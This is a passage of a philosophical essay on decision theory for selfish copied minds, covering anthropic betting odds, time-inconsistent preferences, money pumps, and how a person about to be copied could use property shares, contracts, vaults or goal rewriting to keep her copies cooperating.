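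Dai thought that an agent who reasoned like this would never change its betting odds unless its evidence showed that it could not be in some possible world. But we seem to live in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen somewhere, so evidence would hardly ever show this, and the agent would never learn anything from experience. He concluded that this model of selfishness was highly counterintuitive and reflectively inconsistent, meaning that the agent, judging by its own standards while it plans, would want to act on a different rule from the one it will later act on. He was fairly confident that the model was wrong. Dai preferred approaches closer to the Self-Indication Assumption, though he still didn't know how they should deal with copying or death.

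Armstrong did not accept that his theory gave 50 cents. He averaged over all 100 people, including those who hear "tails" and buy nothing. On heads, 99 people gain 1 − x, and on tails, one person loses x, so the plan is worth

½ × (1/100) × (99(1 − x) − x)

which is positive for any price below 99 cents. The arithmetic is right, but Dai answered that it is a different method from the one Armstrong had used for Room 1. Averaging over everyone who exists would have led Beauty to pay up to 2/3 in Room 1, and Armstrong had said that she would pay only up to 1/2. Whichever method he chooses, one of his answers has to change.

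Armstrong's last public reply, which he called preliminary, was that anyone who considers only the people who heard "heads" must account for the fact that hearing "heads" is much more likely if the coin did land heads. This amounts to revising one's beliefs. In the incubator case, a woman is certain to be in Room 1 if the coin landed heads and has an even chance of being there if it landed tails. Being in Room 1 therefore makes heads twice as likely as tails, which brings her price back up to 2/3. The two men had agreed to continue in a private chat, and the public exchange doesn't show whether Armstrong drew this conclusion.

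Another participant, Manfred, had already raised a similar case, in which failing to revise the probabilities costs money even without a dealer. A coordinator tosses a coin and randomly picks one of ten people as a decider on heads, or nine of them on tails. Each decider says yes or no. "Yes" earns a decider $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails, and "no" earns $700 either way. A selfish participant can expect $455 if she plans to say yes and $350 if she plans to say no. If she then learns that she is a decider but still gives the coin even chances, yes looks worth $550, less than the $700 for no, so she says no. If she takes into account that there are nine deciders on tails and only one on heads, yes is worth $910 and she keeps to her plan. Armstrong agreed with the $455 and $350 figures. He said that selfish agents choose differently before and after they know who they are, so one could argue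 that they should commit in advance.

### Other definitions of selfishness

In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong no longer gives all selfish agents the same price. He names the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal chances of it being either, and on tails both exist. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the woman with her own body, so she places no value on a world where only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty would care about Snow White in that world, because Snow White would have the same mind, but on tails she cares only about herself. For the original coupon, which pays on tails and is offered to everyone, the physically selfish version will pay up to 2/3 and the psychologically selfish version up to 1/2. Armstrong takes this as a sign that selfishness isn't a stable concept.

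The physical definition does not remove the reversal in Room 1, according to another calculation that is not Armstrong's. While she plans, the physically selfish Sleeping Beauty gives a probability of 1/4 to being the only woman, in which case she gains 1 − x, and a probability of 1/2 to tails, on which she loses x/2 on average. The plan is worth ¼(1 − x) − ¼x, so her limit is 1/2. If she learns that she is in Room 1 and counts the whole loss on tails without revising any probabilities, the plan is worth ¼(1 − x) − ½x, and her limit falls to 1/3. Both limits are lower than those of Armstrong's original Beauty, but they still differ. If she does revise her probabilities, she finds heads and tails equally probable in Room 1 and her limit stays at 1/2.

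Beluga supports the thirder's price for selfish agents with an argument that avoids self-locating beliefs. In the argument, a gnome sits in each room before the coin is tossed and will adopt the goals of any woman who appears there. On tails, a woman is certain to appear in each room. On heads, only one woman appears, and she is equally likely to be in either room. Seeing a woman appear is therefore ordinary evidence that makes tails twice as probable as heads, and the gnome would advise her to pay up to 2/3 of a dollar for a coupon on tails. In a later comment, Beluga played devil's advocate and argued that a selfish agent who cares only about people connected to her by a shared past may reject this advice and pay only 50 cents, because she has no such connection to a woman who might have appeared in her room had the coin landed differently.

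Another comment on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* considers a woman who averages over the copies she might be and then learns which room she is in. She would pay up to 1/2 for a coupon on tails before the news and up to 2/3 afterwards. The Self-Sampling Assumption doesn't cause this rise, contrary to the commenter's explanation. Applied in full, it would keep her price at 1/2, because in this version she is equally likely to be in either room however the coin lands. Her price rises because she rules out the case where the coin landed heads and the other room was filled, but doesn't allow for the chance that she would be in the other room on tails. This happens whichever room she hears about, so she knows in advance that her price will rise. A dealer could buy such a coupon from her for 55 cents before she learns her room and sell it back for 65 cents afterwards, leaving her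 ten cents poorer however the coin had landed.

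## Is the change irrational? Copies compared with a person who discounts the future

The woman in Room 1 can keep her price from changing by revising her beliefs properly. But the woman in the red room, who chooses between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for her copy, has no mistaken belief to revise. If she is irrational to keep the unit, the fault must lie in the change in what she wants. Economists and philosophers have long studied a similar change in people who care too much about the near future, and many of them consider it a fault.

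### $100 on day 10 or $120 on day 11

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist R. H. Strotz asked when someone who discounts the future will still want to follow today's plan later, if nothing unexpected happens. He showed that this is guaranteed only if each extra day of waiting lowers the value of a reward by the same proportion.

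Suppose Tom can have $100 on day 10 or $120 on day 11, and he values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. On day 0, the $100 is worth 100/11, or about 9.09, and the $120 is worth 120/12 = 10, so he plans to wait for the $120. On day 10, he can have the $100 at once, so it is worth 100, while the $120 is a day away and worth 60, so he takes the $100.

| Day | Value of $100 on day 10 | Value of $120 on day 11 | What Tom wants |
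|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.09 | 10 | $120 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | no preference |
| 8 | 33.33 | 30 | $100 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | $100 |

On day 0, Tom divides the $100 by 11 and the $120 by 12, so waiting the eleventh day reduces the reward's value by a twelfth, and the extra $20 more than makes up for this. On day 10, he divides the $100 by 1 and the $120 by 2, so waiting the same day halves the value, and the extra $20 is not enough to make up for it. If he instead took 10 percent off for every day of delay, the $120 would always be worth 1.08 times as much as the $100, and he would wait. If he took off 20 percent, it would always be worth 0.96 times as much, and he would plan from the start to take the $100. He would not change his mind in either case.

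Discounting with a formula like Tom's is called hyperbolic discounting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, experiments suggest that humans and other animals often switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller one as the smaller one gets close. One of its examples is a person who always means to save for retirement but prefers one more small treat each time a chance to save comes up. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online reference entry, gives the example of people who repeatedly snooze their alarms.

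Tom counts delay from the present, so his preferences depend on when "now" is, as a selfish copy's depend on who "I" is. He could describe what he wants on day 0 and day 10 in the same words, "money, and preferably soon", and still choose differently. On day 10 he learns only that day 10 has come, just as the woman in the red room learns only that she is the woman in the red room.

The two cases differ in who loses by the change. On day 12, Tom has $20 less than he would have had if he had waited, and he no longer benefits from having had the money a day sooner. He will probably wish he had kept to his plan. The woman in the red room will not regret her change, because the two units would have gone to someone else.

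### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

People facing a change like Tom's can respond in three standard ways. A naive planner adopts whatever plan looks best today and assumes he will carry it out. A naive Tom turns down help with waiting on day 0 because he sees no need for it, then takes the $100 on day 10.

A sophisticated planner predicts what he will want later and plans around it. On day 0, a sophisticated Tom knows that he will take the $100 unless something stops him. That day he values the $120 at 91 cents more than the $100, so he would pay up to that much for an arrangement that forces him to wait. Strotz recommended binding oneself like this where possible. Otherwise, he thought, a person should choose the best plan among those he will actually follow.

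The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the third response in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute planner carries out his plan because he has adopted it, even if he would choose differently without it. A resolute Tom decides on day 0 to wait and does so on day 10, so he gets the $120 and saves the 91 cents. McClennen argued that this can be rational, since the resolute planner does better by his own standards than people who pay to restrain themselves or give up the better plan.

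Nora can also be naive or sophisticated. Suppose someone offers to cancel the choice between one unit and two, and to give each of her copies 0.7 units instead. With equal weights, Nora values this offer at 0.7. If she is naive, she expects the woman in the red room to give the two units away, which she values at 1, so she declines. The woman in the red room then keeps the single unit, which Nora values at only 0.5. A sophisticated Nora would predict this and accept the offer.

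Nora can be sophisticated without deciding whether the woman in the red room is irrational. She can plan around a copy's selfishness as she would plan around a stranger's. Sophistication also gives the woman in the red room no reason to choose differently, because it is advice for people whose later choices will frustrate their plans, and her later choices will not frustrate hers.

Resolute choice is more demanding, because it applies to the copy herself. The woman in the red room remembers deciding the evening before to give the two units away. This memory feels just like Tom's memory of deciding to wait. But Tom gets $20 more if he keeps to his decision, while she gives up her only unit and gets nothing if she keeps to hers.

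It can be hard to see why a person should carry out a plan even when he receives its rewards himself. In a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you earn the money, you will have it before it is time to drink, so drinking would bring you only the illness. And if you know that you won't drink, you can't intend to. A resolute person might form the intention, collect the million and drink. The woman in the red room is in a worse position than that person, who at least has the million.

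Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could also rationally take each step when the time comes. Nora's plan to give away the two units is choosable, but it is not implementable for a selfish copy who decides by what she now wants. A resolute copy avoids the problem by treating Nora's plan as a reason in itself, but if she does this without question, she is no longer deciding and, as Schwarz says of a similar future self, would only be executing the plan.

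A resolute copy still wants the unit she gives up, so resolution is different from a change of goals. It is also less reliable. In an online discussion in 2009, one participant compared deciding never to act against one's copies with deciding to go on a diet. Both are attempts to bind one's later selves, and diets often fail.

### Is a changed preference a mistake?

The same participant asked why his present preferences should bind his future selves. They would probably know more than he did, and he would hate to be bound by what he thought of girls when he was nine. Someone replied that a copy's change of mind has nothing to do with knowledge. Like Armstrong, this person pointed out that people evolved in a world without copying, where it was enough to value the experiences they expected to have themselves. On this view, the copy's change of mind is a quirk of human decision-making, with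 no more evidence behind it than Tom's.

The evolutionary explanation, even if correct, does not show that the woman in the red room is irrational. Evolution also gave people most of their ordinary selfishness, and few would call every selfish choice irrational. The charge of irrationality has to rest on the claim that preferences should not change without new evidence.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts this claim. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, Hanson (2001) pointed out that people expect one person to be consistent over time but tolerate much inconsistency between people, and asked what justifies the difference. Dai and Hanson argued about a related point online in 2009. Hanson had proposed a standard he called pre-rationality, which, as *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains, requires an agent to treat the details of how it came to exist as if they were information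 it had learned. Under this standard, an agent that is confident of something because of its upbringing or a designer's coin toss should take that into account in deciding how confident to be.

Dai asked whether the same standard should apply to goals. If it did, the women in the two rooms would have to have the same goals, since their goals differ only because the machine built them in different places. But everyone's genes and upbringing are accidents too, so the standard would seem to leave all agents with much the same goals. Dai thought this might be a reason to reject pre-rationality altogether.

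Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and preferences are about the person who has them. Beliefs should therefore stay the same if only the person changes, but preferences need not. He argued that if two people can want different things without either being irrational, so can one person at two different times. A conflict between them is unfortunate but not irrational. Dai was surprised, because he had always taken consistency over time to be a standard part of individual rationality. He said that under expected utility theory, an agent whose goals change will make conflicting decisions at different times, just as an agent whose beliefs change without evidence will.

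Hanson's argument works better for the copies than for Tom. Nobody disputes that two people can have different tastes, and the women in the red and blue rooms are two people. To defend Tom, Hanson has to extend the point to one man on day 0 and day 10, a step Dai found surprising. The conflict between Nora and the woman in the red room is an intermediate case. One night separates them, and the woman in the red room has all of Nora's memories up to that night, but the same is true of the woman in the blue room.

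Another argument in the same discussion was that people who could easily bind their future selves, and had no objection to doing so, would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Someone replied that a slave owner would also like his slaves to share his preferences, and asked whether people should treat their future selves as slaves. Whether or not that comparison is fair, the original argument is about the planner. Nora may be foolish to allow a conflict she could easily have prevented, but this doesn't make the woman in the red room irrational for wanting the unit once the conflict exists.

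Another suggestion was that an agent and its future selves could all do better by binding themselves to a compromise between their preferences. This is true of the two women while neither knows which of them will choose, since both then hope that the chooser will give. But once the woman in the red room knows that she is the chooser, she would lose a unit by accepting the compromise, and she has no selfish reason to do so.

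### A creature with new aims every midnight

Some decision theorists admit that a person who first cares about both copies and later about only one has inconsistent preferences, but deny that this makes her irrational. They compare her to a creature that pursues its aims sensibly all day and acquires completely new ones at midnight. On Monday it wants to make beautiful things, and on Tuesday it wants to make people happy. On Monday it would like to prevent the change, but on Tuesday it has no reason to go back to making beautiful things just because it did so on Monday.

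In the evening, Nora knew that there would be two women, and she cared about both. One could object that her preferences never change in this way, and that perhaps she always wanted what was good for the real Nora and only found out in the morning who that was. But if "the real Nora" meant both women in the evening and only one of them in the morning, it hardly matters whether we call this a change in her preference or a change in the meaning of her words.

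Not everyone's preferences change in this way. A woman who wants money only to give it to charity has an impersonal goal, so she would want one copy to give up $1 for another to have $2, and after the fork that copy would still want to. The preference reversal therefore comes from selfishness rather than from good reasoning.

Nora has a better reason than the creature to prevent the change. Her ranking is a weighted average of her two copies' rankings, whereas the creature's Monday interest in beauty plays no part in what it wants on Tuesday. If a coin will decide which copy chooses, each can expect more for herself if both keep Nora's ranking than if both become selfish. The creature's Tuesday self would gain nothing similar if the creature kept its Monday aims.

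In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Dai asks why an agent would want to bind its later self. He finds this puzzling if the agent cares only about the real world and is sure there is just one, because the later self knows more and should be better able to choose. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the later self also has different incentives. He cited a standard puzzle in which a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him when you reach a cash machine. Once you are there, you are better off not paying.

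DiGiovanni's reply fits the women in the two rooms well. The woman in the red room knows everything Nora knew, and she also knows which woman she is. If she and Nora judged by the same standard, Nora would have no reason to distrust her, since she is better informed. But Nora would still overrule her, so they must be judging by different standards.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni goes further and doubts that rationality requires consistency over time at all. He relies on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that you at different times are in principle no more a single decision-maker than you and other people are. On this view, Nora's plan has no special authority over the woman in the red room, and Tom's plan on day 0 has none over Tom on day 10. Anyone who defends the copy this way must therefore also drop the standard complaint against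 Tom.

Philosophers of dynamic choice usually allow some exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that she has no lasting concerns. Tom has lasting concerns, since on most days he wants the larger sum. Selfish copies share no concern that lasts through the fork, because neither wants what Nora wanted for both.

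### Parfit on "I" and "now"

Derek Parfit's argument about self-interest in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes it harder than it may seem to excuse the woman in the red room without also excusing Tom. Parfit argued against the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever will make his own life go best as a whole. This theory treats people and times differently. On this theory, I have reason to care specially about my own life, but I must care equally about every part of it, so a pain next year counts as much as a pain today.

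Parfit argued that it is unstable to be neutral about times but not about persons, as the self-interest theory is. If it can matter to my reasons that a pain will be *mine*, he asked, why can it not matter that the pain is happening *now*? A believer in self-interest might tell Tom that the $120 will be just as much his tomorrow as the $100 is today. A believer in impartial morality could then reply that a pleasure is just as good when somebody else has it. If the believer in self-interest answers that reasons can depend on who one is, Tom can say that they also depend on when one is choosing. Henry Sidgwick had noticed the parallel in the nineteenth century. Parfit concluded that self-interest was open to attack both from people who are neutral about persons as well as times and from people who are neutral about neither.

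The woman in the red room can use part of this argument. If a critic says she ought to give the two units away because last night she wanted to, she can reply that reasons are relative, so what Nora had reason to want then need not be what she has reason to want this morning. A critic who allows her to favour herself over the woman in the blue room can't easily insist that she still act on a preference she no longer has.

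But she could not then object if her later self made the same reply. Suppose that on Tuesday Nora saves half a bar of chocolate for Thursday, when she will enjoy it more, but eats it on Wednesday because Wednesday has arrived. If plans that belong to another time have no authority over her, then neither does the plan she made on Tuesday. So Parfit's argument defends her only if she is willing to accept the same treatment from her future self. Most selfish people are not, because they want to be free to ignore other people but still want to save for their old age.

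She has another defence, which does not depend on relativity to times. Suppose, following Parfit's view of what matters in survival, that a selfish person cares about whoever will carry on her mental life. Before the copying, Nora has two such successors, and if she weights them equally she wants the chooser to give. The woman in the red room has only one successor, herself tomorrow, because the woman in the blue room will not carry on her mental life. So she keeps the unit. Both follow the same principle, but they reach different answers because they have different successors.

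Tom can't defend himself in this way. The man who would receive $120 on day 11 is the successor of the man who takes $100 on day 10, so the principle that one should care about one's successors, without discounting, implies that he should wait. This seems the best reason to think the copy is less at fault than Tom. Parfit did not make this comparison, and his challenge to self-interest still applies to the principle. It is still unclear why the copy should care so much about her own successor and not at all about a woman who shares all her memories except those of the last few hours.

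### A trader who deals with Nora and then with her copy

Economists and philosophers often use money pumps, like the dealer's trades with Beauty, to argue that certain preferences are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He owns computer C and will pay a dollar each time to swap his computer for one he prefers. After three swaps he has computer C again and is three dollars poorer. Alex makes every trade himself, his preferences stay the same, and by those preferences he is worse off than before.

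Something similar can happen to Tom. Suppose he holds a voucher for $100 on day 10. On day 0, a trader charges him 50 cents to change it for a voucher for $120 on day 11, and Tom gladly pays. On day 10, the trader charges him $30 to change it back, and Tom pays again, because $100 now is worth 40 more to him than $120 the next day. He ends up with $69.50, when he could have had $100 by refusing to trade. Tom's preferences do change, but the same man makes both trades and bears the whole loss.

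A trader can also take money from a lineage. Suppose the woman in the red room can take $1 for herself or have $2 sent to the woman in the blue room, and Nora's savings will be divided equally between the two women. In the evening, a trader offers Nora a guarantee that the woman in the red room will give, for a fee of 40 cents. The fee leaves each woman 20 cents poorer, which Nora counts as a loss of 0.2. She expects to gain 0.5 from the guarantee, so she agrees. In the morning, the trader offers to release the woman in the red room for 90 cents. She agrees too, because she can then take the $1 and be ten cents better off than if she had to give.

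| | Woman in the red room | Woman in the blue room | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trader | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Nora pays, and the copy pays for release | −$0.10 | −$0.20 | $1.30 |

Both women are worse off than if the trader had never appeared, but neither made a series of trades that was bad by her own standards. Nora paid the 40 cents, and the woman in the red room paid the 90. By the morning the 40 cents was gone, and paying for release was the best thing the woman in the red room could do for herself. By contrast, the Beauty who paid 13 cents to end up where she started bought both the commitment and the release.

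Even if Nora and the woman in the red room are the same person, who made both trades, the woman in the blue room can also claim to be the same person as Nora, and she didn't pay for a release. Adding up the losses of Nora and both her copies treats the three as a single agent with one set of interests. A selfish copy doesn't accept that they share interests in this way, so the total can't show that she has failed by her own standards.

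Losing money to a trader also doesn't always show that someone is irrational. Schwarz discusses a case in which people's winnings depend on whom they have been paired with. Everyone's partner follows the same decision theory as they do, and as a result causal decision theorists lose $5 each while evidential decision theorists gain $5 on average. A causal decision theorist would have expected to lose $15 if she had refused to play her part, so she did the best she could with the partner she had. Schwarz says that a Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in the agent's own attitudes, and that this one doesn't. Similarly, the woman in the red room loses money because Nora went before her.

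The philosopher Arif Ahmed has argued that a rule against knowingly choosing an act that leaves you worse off than another should also apply to sequences of choices. Schwarz disagrees in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, comparing such sequences with cases in which two people each choose well for themselves but do badly together. The extended rule is less plausible when Nora makes one choice and a copy with different goals makes the next than when one person makes all the choices.

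The trader's scheme also works only if Nora is naive. If she foresaw that he would offer to release the woman in the red room, she would not pay him for a hold he was going to undo. Without the trader, the woman in the red room takes $1, the woman in the blue room gets nothing, and the lineage gets a dollar less than it could have. Nora and the woman in the blue room have reason to regret this, but the woman in the red room has lost nothing.

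Outsiders who profit from the copies' disagreement may also benefit the copies. Hanson observes that the usual arguments about exploitation apply to any group of people with different preferences, because a middleman can make money by arranging trades among them. The members usually gain from these trades, and towns compete to attract businesses that will "exploit" them. He concludes that fear of exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational. He suspects that people care so much about consistency in individuals because it is a sign of mental ability.

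A middleman could do the same for Nora's copies, with both women remaining selfish. The middleman could collect $1.40 from the woman in the blue room and pay $1.10 to the woman in the red room, on condition that she sends the $2. The woman in the red room would have $1.10 instead of $1, the woman in the blue room would have $0.60 instead of nothing, and the middleman would keep 30 cents. With equal weights, Nora would value this at 0.85, compared with 0.5 if the woman in the red room had kept her dollar. If the women could make the deal themselves, they would keep the 30 cents, and the outcome would be worth 1 to Nora, as much as the plan she wanted.

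Such a deal is possible only if the woman in the blue room can offer something in exchange. Dai's example is about units of pleasure, which she can't transfer to the other room. If the woman in the blue room has nothing else to offer, the woman in the red room keeps her one unit, and no broker can profit by persuading her to give it up.

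## Dividing an estate before the fork

Pleasure can't be transferred from one woman to the other, but money can, and Nora can decide before the fork who will get hers. Suppose she has an estate of 100 units, and a woman who owns x units has a welfare of √x. Each extra unit then adds less welfare than the one before. The first 25 units give a welfare of 5, and the other 75 add 5 more.

If Nora gives each copy a weight of 0.5, she values an equal split at √50, or 7.07, and giving everything to one copy at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But once the copies exist, each wants the whole estate, because it would give her 10 and half would give her only 7.07.

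The two women may fight over the estate. Suppose a woman who fights uses up 20 units of it, and takes the rest if the other doesn't fight. If both fight, they share the remaining 60 units.

| Outcome | Welfare in the red room | Welfare in the blue room | Value to Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Both fight | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| One takes all 100 without a fight | 10 | 0 | 5 |
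| Only the woman in the red room fights | 8.94 | 0 | 4.47 |

Each woman does better by fighting, whether she expects the other to hold back (8.94 instead of 7.07) or to fight (5.48 instead of 0). Both therefore fight, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This assumes that neither woman treats her own choice as evidence of what the other will do, though copies may have reason to.

The fight destroys 40 units, but Nora prefers it to one woman taking all 100, because 60 units split between two women bring more welfare than 100 held by one. She would also give up many units to prevent the fight. If a remedy uses up k units and the rest is split equally, each woman's welfare is √((100 − k)/2), which is more than the 5.48 she gets after the fight as long as k is below 40.

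In Dai's example, Nora and the chooser agreed once Nora favoured the chooser strongly enough, but here they never quite agree. With weights w₁ and w₂, Nora's best split of the estate is in the ratio w₁² to w₂². If she gives the woman in the red room a weight of 0.8 and the woman in the blue room 0.2, the ratio is 16 to 1, so she wants about 94 units to go to the red room and 6 to the blue, while the woman in the red room wants those 6 as well.

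### Shares, contracts, locks and new goals

Nora's simplest remedy is to assign the shares herself, so that each woman owns 50 units from the moment she wakes. This requires an authority that protects both women's property and can tell them apart. Telling them apart is harder than with ordinary heirs, because both have Nora's face, fingerprints and signature and remember every password she chose. The woman in the red room could therefore empty the other's bank account. To prevent this, each account needs a key that Nora has never seen, such as a number that the bank leaves in its owner's room. Where the law already protects property, the remedy requires little else.

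Dividing the estate before the fork settles only who owns what at the start, so it doesn't make the copies share later losses. If a fire destroys the 50 units in the blue room, Nora would want the woman in the red room to hand over 25, which would give each of them a welfare of 5. But the woman in the red room keeps her 50, and the outcome is worth only 3.54 to Nora.

A contract can deal with the fire. Before the fork, Nora signs a clause that gives either woman half of the other's share if her own burns. A court enforces the clause, and can easily check both the fire and the payment. Even two selfish women would sign it after waking if they knew that one share would burn but not whose, since each would expect a welfare of 5 with the clause and 3.54 without it. Signing before the fork matters only if one of them would already know after waking that she would be the one to pay.

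It is debatable whether Nora's signature binds her copies. One commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that a person who agrees to the procedure has "consented to being copied, not to become a copy". Another compared this to saying that the person you will be tomorrow never consented to waking up. Nora can partly avoid the question by attaching the terms to the money, so that whoever accepts the 50 units also accepts the terms.

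The contract also needs penalties, which can't exceed what a person owns. Suppose the woman in the red room can steal the other half of the estate, and the court catches thieves with probability p. If it only makes her return the money, she loses nothing by trying. If it also fines her 25 of her own units, her expected utility from stealing is 10(1 − p) + 5p, compared with 7.07 from staying honest, so the fine deters her only if p is above 0.59. Even if the court takes everything she owns, p has to be above 0.29.

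Nora needn't worry that the two women will later agree to cancel the contract. If both consent, neither expects to do worse than under the contract, so Nora's weighted sum doesn't fall either. But it matters who holds the right to grant a release. The trader who sold Nora a guarantee held that right, so he could then sell her copy a release. If the woman in the blue room had held it, she would not have sold a release for less than the $2 she stood to receive, and the woman in the red room would not have paid more than $1.

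A contract penalizes a copy who steals, whereas a lock prevents her from stealing at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between a retirement fund that charges a penalty for withdrawals and the sailor tied to the mast. Nora could put the estate in a vault with a door into each room, and have each door release only 50 units. She would need neither a court nor her copies' consent. But someone else would have to design the vault, because both copies would remember any weakness that Nora knew about.

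The vault costs money to build, and it is inflexible. It can't move 25 units after a fire unless its builder thought of fires and gave it a way to detect them. It also controls only objects, so once a woman has taken out her 50 units, it has no influence on how she treats the other woman.

The remaining remedy is to have the machine give both copies the goal "what is good for both of us". Each woman would then rank the outcomes in the table as Nora does and would want no more than half. After the fire, the woman in the red room would hand over 25 units even if nobody had foreseen it. This remedy requires a machine that can find and rewrite a goal in a mind. Nora pays for the procedure and gives up her copies' selfishness, if she values that.

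This remedy can fail without anyone noticing. A woman whose goal the machine failed to change would behave well while others were watching, and Nora won't be there to see what she does when they aren't. The machine might also change only one of the women. If the woman in the blue room is still selfish and fights for the estate, the changed woman will fight back, because two welfares of 5.48 add up to more than one of 8.94. But whenever the selfish woman would gain more than the changed woman would lose, the changed woman gives and gets nothing in return. Even if both women end up with the same goal, they can still misjudge the facts or get in each other's way.

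### Terms that the copies accept before they exist

Carl Shulman argued that groups of "ems", which are human minds copied into computers, would have large advantages if they shared values. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that most of these gains "seem cheaply achievable via simple long-standard human coordination mechanisms", by which he meant property rights, contracts and trade.

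He added that copies have an advantage over ordinary people, because they can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. An em would agree to start with certain resources, and to its life ending when it could no longer pay for it. He expected some selection in favour of ems who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce loyal devotion to a group. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop the copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying an existing legal system among one person's copies would take little extra effort. Hanson also doubted that shared values are easy to maintain or work well on a large scale.

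For Nora, this means accepting "50 units for each, half of what is left after a fire, and no stealing" before she goes to sleep. She is better placed to write fair terms than most people who draw up contracts, because she expects to be both parties, while two strangers would each push for terms that favour themselves. If she gives both women equal weight, she will choose the terms that bring the most total welfare, and both will remember having chosen them.

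Remembering the terms doesn't give a selfish woman a reason to keep them, so the argument relies on enforcement. Hanson discusses a similar problem in *How to Pay to Exist*, another Overcoming Bias post. Whoever creates a new mind has to pay at once, but the mind produces value only later, so the maker needs a way to be sure of getting paid. The first possible solution he lists is slavery. In *Who Should Exist?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he imagines competing factories that can create minds with whatever debts or rights the factories prefer, and he expects most of these minds to own little beyond what they cost to make. Nora would not enslave women whose welfare she counts as her own, so she needs a court that can find out whether they have kept her terms.

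### What a contract leaves out

Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, pointed out that people drawing up a contract often can't specify everything that might matter, because they may be unable to describe a situation precisely enough for a court to verify later that it has occurred. Economists call such a contract incomplete.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists several reasons why contracts are incomplete. People fail to think of a circumstance, or they decide that covering it isn't worth the effort. They leave out terms that would be expensive to enforce or that depend on something a court cannot observe or verify. Even a contract that looks complete may miss what its parties meant. If you promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, you probably don't mean to pay for rotten ones.

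Gaps like this can upset Nora's equal split. Suppose the estate is land, and the only well is on the half that goes to the woman in the red room. The other half is worth 50 units with clean water and 10 without it. Nora adds a clause requiring the woman in the red room to supply water, but forgets to specify that it must be clean. The woman in the red room lets the water turn salty and offers to clean it for just under 40 units, and the woman in the blue room pays. The red half ends up with nearly 90 units and the blue half with little more than 10. This outcome is worth about 6.32 to Nora, compared with the 7.07 she planned.

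This example follows one in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017). A power plant has settled next to a coal mine, and their contract lets the mine deliver coal that is expensive to burn, so the mine can demand a high price for better coal. Hart's solution is for the plant to buy the mine, because an owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Nora can do much the same by giving the well to the woman in the blue room and compensating the other with more land. But the woman in the blue room might then withhold water herself, so Nora would do better to put a well on each half if she can.

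Nora could appoint a trustee to handle events she didn't foresee, with instructions to do whatever is best for the two women on average. If one of them caught a disease that nobody had heard of before the fork, the trustee could move money to her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly note that people sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate later or to have a better-informed third party fill them. The trustee would need wages and might be dishonest, but could deal with many unforeseen events, as long as the trustee could observe them.

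### An evening's honest thought

Contracts can also influence some choices that nobody sees. Suppose the woman in the red room notices smoke from the blue room, and nobody knows that she has noticed. If she is selfish and has no contract with the other woman, she may not raise the alarm. But if Nora signed the clause about fires, the woman in the red room will lose 25 units if the other woman's share burns, so she raises the alarm. The court doesn't need to know what she saw. But the clause also gives each woman less reason to be careful with candles, since she can recover 25 units after a fire.

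Suppose the woman in the blue room is wondering whether to leave her job, and she asks the woman in the red room for advice because nobody else understands her so well. Thinking hard about the question for an evening would lower the adviser's welfare by 1 unit and raise the other woman's by 2. The adviser could instead give it no thought and say only that the decision is difficult. These are the payoffs in Dai's example, so Nora wants the adviser to do the thinking, but a selfish adviser won't.

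None of the first three remedies helps with this. The estate isn't involved, so neither the assigned shares nor the vault makes any difference. A contract could require each woman to give the other her best advice, but a court can't observe how hard somebody thought. It can't judge by the result either, because good advice can turn out badly and a lazy answer is sometimes right. The woman in the blue room could pay for the advice, but she would get the same vague answer. If the machine had given both women the copy-inclusive goal, the woman in the red room would spend the evening thinking, because 2 is more than 1.

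Hart describes similar behaviour between buyers and sellers. People often give less than their best without breaking a contract, for example by withholding information that would make the other side's work easier. He calls this "shading". In his theory with Moore, people shade only when they feel badly treated. He and two colleagues tested this with students who played buyers and sellers. Sellers who had accepted a fixed price in an auction before the trade rarely shaded, even though the price left them almost no profit. Sellers shaded much more when the contract let the buyer choose the price later.

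This gives Hanson some support, since neither of Nora's copies could feel that the other had imposed the terms on her. But shading cost the seller a little in the experiment, so a seller who cared only about her own earnings would never have done it. The woman in the red room saves effort by giving a lazy answer, so she would do it however fairly she felt Nora had treated her. The experiment is therefore more encouraging about copies of ordinary people, who care about fairness, than about the strictly selfish copies in this example.

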